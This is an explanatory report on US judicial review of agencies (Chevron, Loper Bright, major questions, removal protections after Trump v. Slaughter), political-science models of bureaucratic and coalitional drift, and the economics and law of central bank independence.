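From 1984 to 2024 the main rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a dispute about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required states to demand permits for building or modifying "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source. Suppose a plant installs a boiler that emits 100 tons a year and shuts down another that emitted the same amount. The new boiler needs a permit if each boiler counts as a source, but not if the whole plant does, because the plant's total emissions have not risen. Treating the plant as one source makes it easier for companies to grow but does less to reduce pollution.

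In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which overruled *Chevron*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) summarised the earlier decision's two steps for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute. At step one, judges used their ordinary tools of interpretation to ask whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, its answer bound the agency. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, judges moved to step two and accepted the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if they would have chosen another. In *Chevron* itself, the justices found that Congress had not settled what "source" meant and accepted the agency's reading, although the agency had changed it over the years.

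Justice Elena Kagan gave the fullest recent defence of this approach in her *Loper Bright* dissent. One of her examples is a law requiring "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon. Someone has to decide how many aircraft may fly over the canyon, where and when, and the definitions of those words don't settle it. Kagan argued that Congress would usually want an agency to make such choices, because agencies employ specialists, see how a term works across many cases, and answer to a president, who answers to voters.

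The last of these reasons is a democratic argument for deference, but it does little to protect what the enacting Congress intended, because a president elected twenty years later may want something quite different.

### Hard look review

An agency can stay within its statute and still lose in court if it reasons badly. Under "hard look" review, judges ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and alternatives and explained its choice. The leading case, from 1983, concerned a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone.

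Hard look review makes abrupt reversals harder to defend. Under a doctrine the Court named in *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments* (2025) (see Wildermuth 2026), an agency that reverses course must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider people who relied on the old policy. But the review tests how well an agency explains its decision, so an agency that departs from what Congress wanted can survive it with a good explanation.

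### Major questions

The Court has been less willing to trust agencies with decisions of great economic or political importance. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a plan to cut carbon dioxide from power plants, partly by shifting generation away from coal. The Court held that the agency needed "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of that size, and that an obscure section of the Clean Air Act did not provide it. In 2023 it used the same rule, known as the major questions doctrine, to stop the Department of Education from cancelling about $430 billion in student debt.

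Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026), in *Summer 2026 Update*, describe how the justices disagree about what this doctrine is. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objects that an agency could then lose even when its reading is the better one. She regards the doctrine as ordinary reading in context. In her example, a parent gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. The instruction literally covers the trip, but few parents would think they had authorised it unless they had left park tickets on the counter.

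Courts use Barrett's version to work out what Congress meant when it passed a law. Under the version she criticises, they may depart from that meaning to make Congress take large decisions itself.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six Supreme Court justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

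Only Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine, which some commentators had doubted this Court would ever use against a Republican president's main policies. Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary interpretation, and the legal scholar Ronald Levin argues in The Regulatory Review that Roberts would probably have reached it that way too. Levin therefore expects the doctrine to matter less than once seemed likely. The ruling did not end the policy, because Trump reimposed some tariffs under other statutes. Importers are now challenging those tariffs.

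### Loper Bright

The case that ended *Chevron* deference concerned a federal rule requiring some herring boats to carry observers and pay them up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut owners' annual returns by as much as 20 percent. The statute expressly allowed such charges in certain other fisheries but did not mention herring. Two appeals courts upheld the rule. In June 2024, six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron* without deciding whether the boats had to pay.

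The majority in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which directs a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that even an unclear statute has a best meaning, and that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". He added that many ambiguities are unintentional, so they are poor evidence that Congress wanted the agency to resolve them. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the Act does not specify how judges should decide questions of law, and that a judge who rules on whether an agency's reading is reasonable is also deciding a question of law.

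The U.S. Supreme Court still left agencies considerable discretion. Congress can tell an agency to define a term, let it fill in the details of a programme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges must then determine the limits of the agency's discretion and check its reasoning within them. If the smoke statute called for a "reasonable" limit, the agency might still be free to choose among many numbers. Judges may also give weight to an agency's experience if they find it persuasive. Earlier decisions that upheld rules under *Chevron* remain binding.

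Days later, in *Corner Post*, the Court made it easier to challenge old rules. The six-year deadline for many lawsuits now starts when a rule first harms the person suing. A shop that opened in 2018 could therefore contest a 2011 rule on debit card fees.

### How often agencies win

The best-known evidence that *Chevron* mattered is *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker. They examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 through 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71 percent. Agencies won about 77 percent of the time when judges applied *Chevron*, 56 percent when judges gave the agency's view only persuasive weight, and 38.5 percent when judges decided entirely for themselves, according to the Federalist Society's *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts*. Under *Chevron*, agencies won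 94 percent of the cases that reached step two and 39 percent of those that ended at step one.

These gaps do not show how many cases came out differently because of *Chevron*. Judges could call a statute ambiguous and defer only when they already agreed with the agency's reading, and otherwise call the statute clear.

Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, looked instead for changes over time in how often agencies won, using language models to screen about 500,000 published cases going back to 1875. Agencies won roughly 60 percent of their appeals-court cases before 1937, when judges were supposed to decide legal questions mostly for themselves. They won about the same share from 1938 to 1983, when deference was patchy, and under *Chevron*. For the years around 1984, when *Chevron* was decided, nearly all his estimates ruled out a change as large as five percentage points, which is the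 average difference between two appeals courts picked at random.

One explanation is that agencies used their extra freedom to adopt bolder readings. Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?* describes a survey of 128 federal rule drafters, some of whom indicated that their agency was more aggressive when it expected *Chevron* deference. Stiglitz argues that a cautious agency would use only part of its extra freedom this way, so its win rate should still have risen somewhat. He thinks judges' workload matters more. A judge with a few young clerks has little time to master a complicated programme, and siding with the agency is usually easier under any doctrine.

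Stiglitz also assumes that most important interpretations end up in court, partly because a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that 80 percent of its rules did. Goodson, Szeto and a colleague compiled data on all 1,870 major federal rules from 1996 through Trump's first term and found that almost four fifths never reached a court. If a change in doctrine affects which rules people challenge, agencies' win rate can stay level even though they have gained or lost power.

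*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* decision was binding | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of unclear words | 49 | 27 | 55% |
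| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Agencies won 57 percent of the recent cases, which is below the 71 percent that Barnett and Walker found but almost exactly the average that Stiglitz found for appeals courts over the past century. The recent sample is small and covers different courts and different rules from the earlier studies. The differences between the rows are more informative, though judges' own choices affect these as well. Agencies still win most cases in which a court finds that Congress gave them discretion, so lawyers on both sides now have good reason to argue about whether it did.

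Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) interprets agencies' lower win rate as judges correcting agencies that had drifted beyond their authority. The win rate cannot show this, because it counts a loss the same way whether the agency or the judge misread the statute.

### What congressional drafters expected

Both sides in *Loper Bright* made claims about what Congress wants when it writes an unclear law. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, had asked 137 congressional staff members who draft laws, drawn from both parties and both chambers. Eighty-two percent knew *Chevron* by name, and 91 percent said that one reason for unclear wording was to leave decisions to agencies. Nearly all also mentioned the need to get legislators to agree, and many mentioned lack of time. Most expected Congress to settle major questions itself.

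The survey therefore gives some support to both Kagan and Roberts. Drafters often meant to delegate, but they also left words unclear for other reasons. In the survey's second article, Bressman and Gluck report that staffing, committee structure and the legislative process influence drafting more than judges' rules do. The respondents were staff rather than elected legislators, and their answers are weak evidence about laws passed before 1984, including much of the Clean Air Act.

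The findings raise a problem for applying *Loper Bright* to laws written between 1984 and 2024. If drafters left a word open because they expected courts to defer to the agency, a judge who now chooses a single best meaning may depart from what they intended.

### Limits on delegation itself

The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress may give agencies, even when it does so clearly. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, but in practice this requirement has demanded very little. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935 (*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, *Harvard Law Review*).

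In 2019 four justices signalled that they might strengthen the nondelegation doctrine, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court declined to do so. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Telephone companies must pay into it, and the Federal Communications Commission decides how much. Opponents objected that Congress had set neither a tax rate nor a maximum. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, held that the law gave enough guidance on how much to raise and what to spend it on. She also wrote that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power.

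Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had earlier shown interest in a stricter test, suggested that the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* had removed much of the need for one. Hickman and colleagues think this is the most likely reason the Court lost interest in a stricter test. The tariff decision fits their view, since the Court decided the case by interpreting the statute. The Court's other major ruling on agencies in 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss agency leaders.

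### Restoring the law or replacing it

Supporters of *Loper Bright* can point out that judges do not run the programmes they review, and so have no agency budget or mission to protect. An agency that interprets the limits of its own power has an obvious interest in the answer. Gorsuch added that under *Chevron* agencies kept changing their readings as presidents came and went, so nobody could rely on the law. The evidence for this last point is poor. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* reports a study by Lisa Bressman and Kevin Stack of appeals decisions in Washington, which found that agencies rarely reversed a reading once the court had upheld it under *Chevron*.

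Critics reply that judges have policy preferences too. Barnett, Boyd and Walker, in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, discuss evidence that politics influenced appeals judges even under *Chevron*. They also found, as Kagan noted in her dissent, that judges agreed with one another more often when they used *Chevron* than when they decided without deferring. Removing deference may therefore give judges' own views more influence.

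Critics also object that judges will fix the meaning of old laws. Under *Chevron*, an agency could replace one permissible reading with another as circumstances changed. If a court now rules that "source" means a single boiler, the agency cannot redefine it as the whole plant unless Congress passes a new law. A fixed meaning protects the enacting coalition from later presidents, but it also removes some flexibility the coalition may have wanted.

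The case for judges interpreting statutes independently is strongest when Congress settled a question and the agency prefers a different answer. It is weaker when Congress never considered the question, because judges then have no earlier decision to restore and must make their own choice, usually knowing less about the subject than the agency does.

### When a settlement causes drift

Some lawsuits move policy away from the statute even when the judge has no policy preference. Interest groups often sue agencies on behalf of the people the agencies serve, such as children in foster care, and courts let the two sides negotiate a remedy. *Structural reform litigation* (2006) uses a spatial model to show that this bargaining can create bureaucratic drift.

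Lawsuits are least reliable as a check on an agency when the agency and the group suing it want to move policy in the same direction. Suppose a child welfare law calls for a staffing level of 40, the agency would like 55 and the plaintiffs want 70. A judge who simply enforced the law would order 40. But both sides prefer 55 to 40, so they settle on 55 or higher, and the judge approves the deal because nobody in the courtroom objects. The legislature, which wanted 40 and has to pay for the extra staff, took no part in the talks. If the agency had wanted 20, no settlement could have been better than 40 for both sides, and the judge would have enforced the level set by law.

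## When the legislature changes rather than the agency

In the child welfare example, the legislature still wanted the staffing level its law called for, but legislatures often stop supporting laws they passed earlier. Members lose their seats and majorities change hands, so an agency that keeps to an old law may displease the Congress that now funds it. If the new politicians steer the agency or change the law, the result is called coalitional drift. One example is the disapproval votes that follow a change of president.

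It is not clear that an agency should resist the new politicians. Voters chose them, and the old coalition may have lost because people disliked its policies. But a statute remains law until Congress repeals it. A president who gets an agency to abandon the statute's aims has changed policy without the consent of the House or the Senate, and repeal would have required both.

### Horn and Shepsle's dilemma

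The economist Murray Horn and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle described the problem in a 1989 comment on McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's article about deck-stacking. They pointed out that a group will offer fewer votes or less campaign money for a law if it expects the next majority to undo it. The coalition behind a law therefore wants protection against its successors as well as the agency.

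Horn and Shepsle argued that these two protections conflict. To stop officials from following their own preferences, the coalition can keep them dependent on politicians through yearly budgets, frequent hearings and leaders who are easy to replace. But whoever wins the next election inherits these tools. To guard against the next election, the coalition can insulate the agency, for example by giving its leaders long fixed terms, limiting the grounds for firing them or funding the agency through fees. Fee funding prevents a hostile Congress from cutting off the agency's money, but it also prevents a friendly Congress from doing so when it thinks the agency has gone astray.

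Some controls partly avoid the conflict. A statute that sets the smoke limit at exactly 40 binds both the agency and a new president, though it gives up the agency's expertise. A right to sue also works against both, because an environmental group can go to court whether the staff or the White House caused the departure.

### Can a legislature intend anything?

The concept of coalitional drift depends on the enacting coalition having had an intent. Shepsle himself argued against that idea in a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. Members vote for the same bill for different reasons, and what a majority prefers can depend on the order of the votes. For example, if three equal factions are choosing between a mild smoke limit, a strict one, and a strict one with aid for factory towns, the winner can depend on which two options are voted on first.

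| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists who dislike spending | Strict | Mild | Strict with aid |
| Friends of industry | Mild | Strict with aid | Strict |
| Members from factory towns | Strict with aid | Strict | Mild |

Two of the three factions prefer a strict law to a mild one, two prefer the mild law to a strict law with aid, and two prefer the strict law with aid to the strict law without it, so every option loses to another. If the chamber votes first between the strict law without aid and the mild law, and then between the winner and the strict law with aid, it will pass the strict law with aid. If it leaves the mild law until last, it will pass the mild law. The result therefore depends as much on who set the agenda as on what the majority wanted.

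In *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, the legal scholar Doerfler (2017) agrees with Shepsle that legislative intent is a fiction but thinks Shepsle's explanation is too simple. Doerfler argues that a corporation also has many members, yet it can have intentions because it has a structure for delegating decisions, which Congress lacks. Another legal scholar, Victoria Nourse, calls the sceptical argument "cheap" in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*. She argues that groups like Congress do make decisions, and that a judge who looks for intent is looking for what those decisions mean, not for a shared state of mind.

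Judges can apply a principle from Nourse's *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, that Congress's later decisions about a text override its earlier ones. If the House had passed a limit of 30 and the Senate 50 before they agreed on 40, a speech in favour of the House bill would be poor evidence of what the final law means.

Horn and Shepsle's argument needs no more than this, because the coalition only wants to protect the 40 it agreed on.

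### When insulation pays

In the original smoke-limit example, the House wants 30, the Senate wants 50 and the law sets the limit at 40. Now a president who wants 80 replaces the one who wanted 60. An agency that obeys the president moves the limit to 80, and the president vetoes any attempt to bring it down. An insulated agency instead sets whatever limit its staff want, whether that is 45 or 75.

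The obedient agency's 40-point departure is coalitional drift. The 35-point departure by staff who want 75 is bureaucratic drift, and it is almost as bad for the enacting coalition. Insulating the agency reduces the departure by 35 points if the staff want 45, but by only 5 if they want 75.

The results differ when elected politicians change in other ways. Each cell below shows the limit the agency sets and, in brackets, how far that limit is from the law. An insulated agency must still set a limit that at least one elected actor will protect.

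| After the election | Agency obeys the president | Insulated, staff want 45 | Insulated, staff want 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President wants 80 | 80 (40) | 45 (5) | 75 (35) |
| President wants 20 | 20 (20) | 45 (5) | 50 (10) |
| President wants 45 | 45 (5) | 45 (5) | 50 (10) |
| President wants 45, Senate wants 70 | 45 (5) | 45 (5) | 70 (30) |

Insulation helps when future presidents may be extreme and the staff are likely to stay close to the law. It can also help when the staff want 75, because a president who wants 20 would move an obedient agency to 20, while an insulated agency can go no higher than the Senate's 50. It does the most harm in the last row, where a moderate president would have kept the agency near the law but a more extreme Senate protects its staff.

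The coalition has to choose without knowing who will work at the agency in twenty years, but it does know something about its own prospects. If it expects to keep the presidency, it has little reason to give up control. Insulation should therefore be more common when the coalition expects to lose power or already faces a hostile president.

### Tests on trade, the states and agency design

In a 1996 article on US trade laws from 1890 to 1990, Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gave the president less discretion when the other party held the White House, much the same pattern as in their study of postwar laws. In 1934, for example, a Democratic Congress let Franklin Roosevelt cut tariffs by up to half in trade agreements without coming back for approval. Forty years later, a Democratic Congress let a Republican president negotiate over a wider range of trade barriers, but both chambers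 had to approve the resulting changes to the law. This is good evidence that legislators worry about the current president, but weaker evidence of whether they plan for later ones.

A study of the American states better separates legislators' wish to control the current executive from their wish to protect policies from their successors. Most states have their own version of the Administrative Procedure Act, adopted at different times. In *The political economy of state-level administrative procedure acts*, de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh (2004) found that a state was more likely to adopt one when a large Democratic majority in the legislature faced a Republican governor, which suggests that legislators wanted to control the governor. Adoption was also more likely when Democratic control looked temporary, as we would expect if legislators wanted to guard against their successors. This matches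 McNollgast's account of why New Deal Democrats accepted the federal act in 1946.

However, the pattern held only for Democrats. If procedures were equally good insurance for both parties, Republicans who expected to lose power should have wanted them too. One possible reason for the difference is that procedures slow all change, which helps the party with more existing programmes to protect.

In a 2003 book on federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, David Lewis found that Congress was more likely to insulate new agencies from the president under divided government. Presidents created more than half of the agencies themselves, by executive action, and seldom insulated those.

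Lewis also found that 62 percent of the agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997, and that a change in who held power made termination more likely. Insulated agencies lasted longer. This supports the idea that insulation protects a coalition's work, but Congress may have insulated the agencies with the strongest support, which might have lasted anyway. An agency can also outlive the policy it was set up to pursue. The Federal Trade Commission has existed since 1914, but it was far more ambitious in 1977 than in 1982.

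### The end of Humphrey's Executor

The Federal Trade Commission was the model in American law for insulating agencies from the president. Congress gave it five members with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who stood in the way of the New Deal, without alleging any of these. Humphrey sued and died during the case. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for his estate, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and so did not belong to the president alone. Congress later created dozens of similar agencies.

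In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot be responsible for officials he cannot dismiss. He relied on a 1789 debate in the First Congress, which he read as recognising the president's power to dismiss officials, and on a 1926 decision about a postmaster. The majority considered all of the commission's work executive, including writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies, so the president must be able to fire the commissioners at will. The majority left open whether the same applies to some specialised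 courts, and a separate ruling that day kept the Federal Reserve's protections.

Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it designed these agencies. Roberts replied that this was the problem, because insulating an agency from the president does not insulate it from politics and tends to give Congress more influence over it. Clinton, Lewis and Selin's survey of federal executives gives this some support. Limits on firing therefore protected a law from later presidents much better than from later congressional committees. In 1980, for example, Congress curbed the Federal Trade Commission's powers.

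Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented, arguing that the Constitution mentions removal only by impeachment and that Congress had been limiting removal since at least 1887. Presidents of both parties had signed these laws. She also argued that other protections depend on the limits on firing. Without those limits, a rule that reserves seats for both parties means little, because the president can dismiss everyone from the other party, and a seven-year term can end on any day. By the time of the ruling, the commission had only two members left.

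Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of the dissenters' worry about Congress. He doubted that Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. The agencies still have that power, though they have lost their protection from presidential control. Congress could grant the power with a simple majority and the president's signature, but it needs two thirds of both chambers to take it back if the president objects. In response, Gorsuch wants the Court to limit how much Congress can delegate.

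In the smoke-limit example, suppose the coalition gave the agency wide discretion only because the staff wanted 45 and no president could replace their leaders. Without that protection, a president who wants 80 can set the limit at 80. The coalition might have preferred to write 40 into the law or pass no law.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways for Congress to respond. Congress can withdraw an agency's powers, divide them among other agencies or abolish the agency. It can also require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees.

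Voting rules are the closest substitute for limits on firing, if Congress writes them carefully. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to issue a rule, and the president's party can hold only three seats. The president then needs at least one vote from the other party, and firing that party's members does not help because three votes are still too few. But if the law requires the votes of four fifths of the members in office, the president can fire the other party's members, and the remaining three can issue the rule.

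Such a rule stops a president from using the commission for new purposes. It does not stop a president who wants the commission to quit enforcing the law, since a commission that cannot act cannot enforce it. Most of these options also require a new statute, which Trump could veto. The Senate can reject a nominee on its own, and it will have a Democratic majority from January 2027.

### Reclassifying civil servants

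Limits on firing leaders were only one form of insulation. Most career staff have civil service protection, which lets them appeal dismissal. The law makes an exception for jobs that involve confidential work on policy, and presidents have mostly applied that exception to political appointees. The Trump administration has extended it to career staff through a category called Schedule Policy/Career, formerly Schedule F. Gorsuch's opinion cites a 2026 regulation that covers "tens of thousands" of additional positions.

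On 3 June 2026 Trump ordered the first large transfer, which affected close to 8,000 workers (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). Agencies had one week to carry it out (Wagner, 2026, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). By August the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*).

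The White House argues that the change will make staff more accountable (Hunt, 2026, *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*). It could reduce bureaucratic drift of the kind Wood found at the Environmental Protection Agency under Reagan, where staff resisted their political superiors. But staff who resist may be keeping to the statute when a president departs from it. Gailmard and Patty's model suggests another drawback, because officials who may soon lose their jobs have less reason to become experts.

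The administration has also dismissed some employees outside the new category, claiming that the Constitution lets the president fire them whatever the civil service law requires. *Trump v. Slaughter* did not settle that claim. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). Federal judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument in October (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In early December another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's lawsuit to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

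## Central banks: independence by design and widening mandates

The Supreme Court kept the limits on dismissing governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, on the same day it let the president dismiss Federal Trade Commissioners at will. A central bank sets short-term interest rates and lends to other banks in a crisis. Many governments have deliberately made their central banks hard to control. Economists have argued that a government can get lower inflation by choosing a central banker who disagrees with it, whereas in the cases covered so far in this report, an agency's disagreement with the legislature has mostly been a problem for the legislature.

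### Why a promise of low inflation fails

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it into a model of inflation in 1983. Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If inflation is higher than they expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to prices, firms hire more people and output rises for a while. Expected inflation has no such effect because wages already allow for it.

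The government in the model dislikes inflation but would also like output to be above its normal level. Its loss is

loss = π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and k is the gain in output the government seeks. Surprise inflation, π − πᵉ, raises output by the same amount. The number λ measures how much the government cares about output relative to inflation. Suppose λ is 0.5 and k is 4.

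If the government promises zero inflation and everybody believes it, πᵉ is 0 by the time the government acts. The inflation rate that minimises its loss is then λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), or about 1.3. Breaking the promise reduces its loss from 8 to about 5.3. But workers and firms can foresee this. If they expect 1.3, the government's best choice rises to about 1.8, and if they expect 1.8 it rises again. Inflation settles only where the government has no reason to exceed what people expect, which is at

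π = πᵉ = λk = 0.5 × 4 = 2.

The government gets 2 points of inflation but no gain in output, because everyone expected the inflation. Its loss is 12, compared with 8 if it could have committed to zero inflation. Economists call the extra inflation, λk, the inflation bias.

### The conservative banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on inflation. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.4. The loss, measured with the government's own λ of 0.5, falls from 12 to about 8.2.

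This is the opposite of the ally principle, which assumes that the trouble comes from the agent's preferences. Here it comes from the government's own temptation to break its promise, so a banker who shared the government's preferences exactly would produce the same 2 points of inflation as the government. The government must therefore be unable to overrule or replace the banker after people have set their wages, because otherwise people would expect 2 points of inflation again.

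A central banker who cared only about inflation would do too little to cushion the economy against shocks, such as a jump in oil prices. The table adds shocks that are equally likely to raise or lower output by the amount shown. Every loss is measured by the government's preferences.

| Banker | Average inflation | Loss without shocks | Loss with shocks of 3 | Loss with shocks of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
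| λ = 0.5, like the government | 2 | 12 | 15 | 60 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 12.0 | 68.9 |
| λ = 0, cares only about inflation | 0 | 8 | 12.5 | 80 |
| λ = 0.5, but aims for inflation of −2 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 56 |

The banker with a λ of 0.1 does best of the first three when shocks are small, but when they are large, that banker lets output swing so much that the government would have done better with its own preferences. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker's weight on inflation is large but finite. In this example, the best λ is about 0.14 when shocks are 3 and about 0.39 when they are 12.

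The last row shows a remedy the Swedish economist Lars Svensson proposed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The government appoints a banker who shares its preferences, then gives the banker an inflation target below the rate it wants by exactly the size of the bias. The banker aims for −2, ends up at 0 and cushions shocks as the government would. This beats a conservative banker in every column, but the bank would miss its target every year, which might be hard to explain to the public.

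Some economists doubt that this inflation bias exists. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, said that he and his colleagues had never tried to push output above its normal level. In the model, the bias disappears without that goal. Bennett McCallum objected that delegation only moves the problem, since a government that cannot resist surprise inflation may not resist firing the central banker either. But people notice a firing at once, so it may be easier to deter.

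### Does independence lower inflation?

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. The inflation data cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Over that period prices rose by about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and by about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand.

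Alesina and Summers also found little sign that political control of the central bank affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment. Many economists took this to mean that independence lowers inflation without harming growth or employment. The finding fits Rogoff's explanation less well, because a central banker who neglects output should make output more variable.

Sixteen countries are a small sample, and later researchers have used much larger ones. In 1992 Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that frequent replacement of the central bank's governor predicted inflation in developing countries, but legal independence did not. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, who studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. Davide Romelli has since tracked central bank laws in 154 countries, which lets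 researchers compare the same country before and after a reform.

Even these comparisons may not show that independence lowers inflation, because both may have a common cause. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries where a strong financial sector opposes inflation tend to have both low inflation and an independent central bank. If he is right, a country that copied Germany's central bank law without similar political opposition to inflation would achieve little. Many countries also reformed their central banks in the 1990s, when inflation was falling almost everywhere, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the reforms.

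Legal independence is also a poor guide to independence in practice. Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted low interest rates, removed three governors between 2019 and 2021. Inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

Studies of political pressure avoid some of these problems because they do not rely on the wording of laws. Carola Binder found from reports on central banks around the world that about a tenth of them faced political pressure at any given time, and that this pressure was associated with higher inflation. Thomas Drechsel counted American presidents' contacts with Fed officials since 1933 and used Richard Nixon's push for low interest rates to separate pressure from ordinary consultation. He found that pressure raised prices for years and did little to raise output, much as the model predicts. That result depends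 heavily on Nixon's example. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it likely that real independence helps keep inflation down, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The European Central Bank

The case for independence concerns interest rates and inflation, but central banks now do much else. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets policy for the countries that use the euro. The EU's treaties make stable prices its primary objective and require it to support the EU's general economic policies as long as this does not endanger that objective. They do not define stable prices, so the bank chose its own target, now 2 percent. Changing the treaties requires every member state's consent, which gives the bank far more protection than an agency has in the smoke-limit model.

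The treaties also forbid the bank to buy debt directly from governments. In 2015, with inflation below target and its interest rate already near zero, it began to buy government bonds from investors on a large scale. By the end of 2018 it had bought about €2.6 trillion of bonds, most of them public debt. Critics argued that it was indirectly financing governments. The bank replied that lowering long-term interest rates was the only way left to bring inflation back to its target. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this argument in 2018.

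On 5 May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling. The judges thought the EU court had reviewed the programme so leniently that its decision did not bind Germany. They objected that the European Central Bank had not shown it had weighed its inflation goal against the effects on savers, house prices and weak companies, though they did not find that it was illegally financing governments. Unless the bank showed this weighing within three months, Germany's own central bank would have to stop taking part.

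The ECB supplied documents on its reasoning, the German parliament accepted them in July, and the purchases continued. The ruling worked much like hard look review in the United States, since the bank had to explain its policy but did not have to change it.

Climate policy is further from the original task. From October 2022 the ECB favoured companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds. It argued that climate change threatens price stability and the value of the bank's assets, and that supporting EU climate policy is part of its secondary objective. The European Parliament had encouraged this in non-binding resolutions. The secondary objective gives the bank a reasonable legal argument, but it does not rank the EU's many policies, so the bank must choose which to support.

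### The Federal Reserve

Congress has given the Fed broader goals since 1977, including maximum employment and stable prices. Its bond holdings grew from under $1 trillion before the 2008 financial crisis to about $9 trillion in 2022, according to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026). They included about $2.7 trillion of mortgage securities, which the Fed was still adding to in 2021 while house prices were rising fast. The law lets the Fed buy such securities but does not specify how many, so it is hard to show that the Fed went against Congress's intent.

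Congress has controlled emergency lending much more closely. A 1932 law let the Fed lend to businesses in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and in 2008 the Fed used it to rescue the insurer AIG. Two years later Congress banned rescues of single firms and required the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency programmes. In March 2020 Congress set aside up to $454 billion to back Fed lending to companies, states and cities. It closed those programmes that December.

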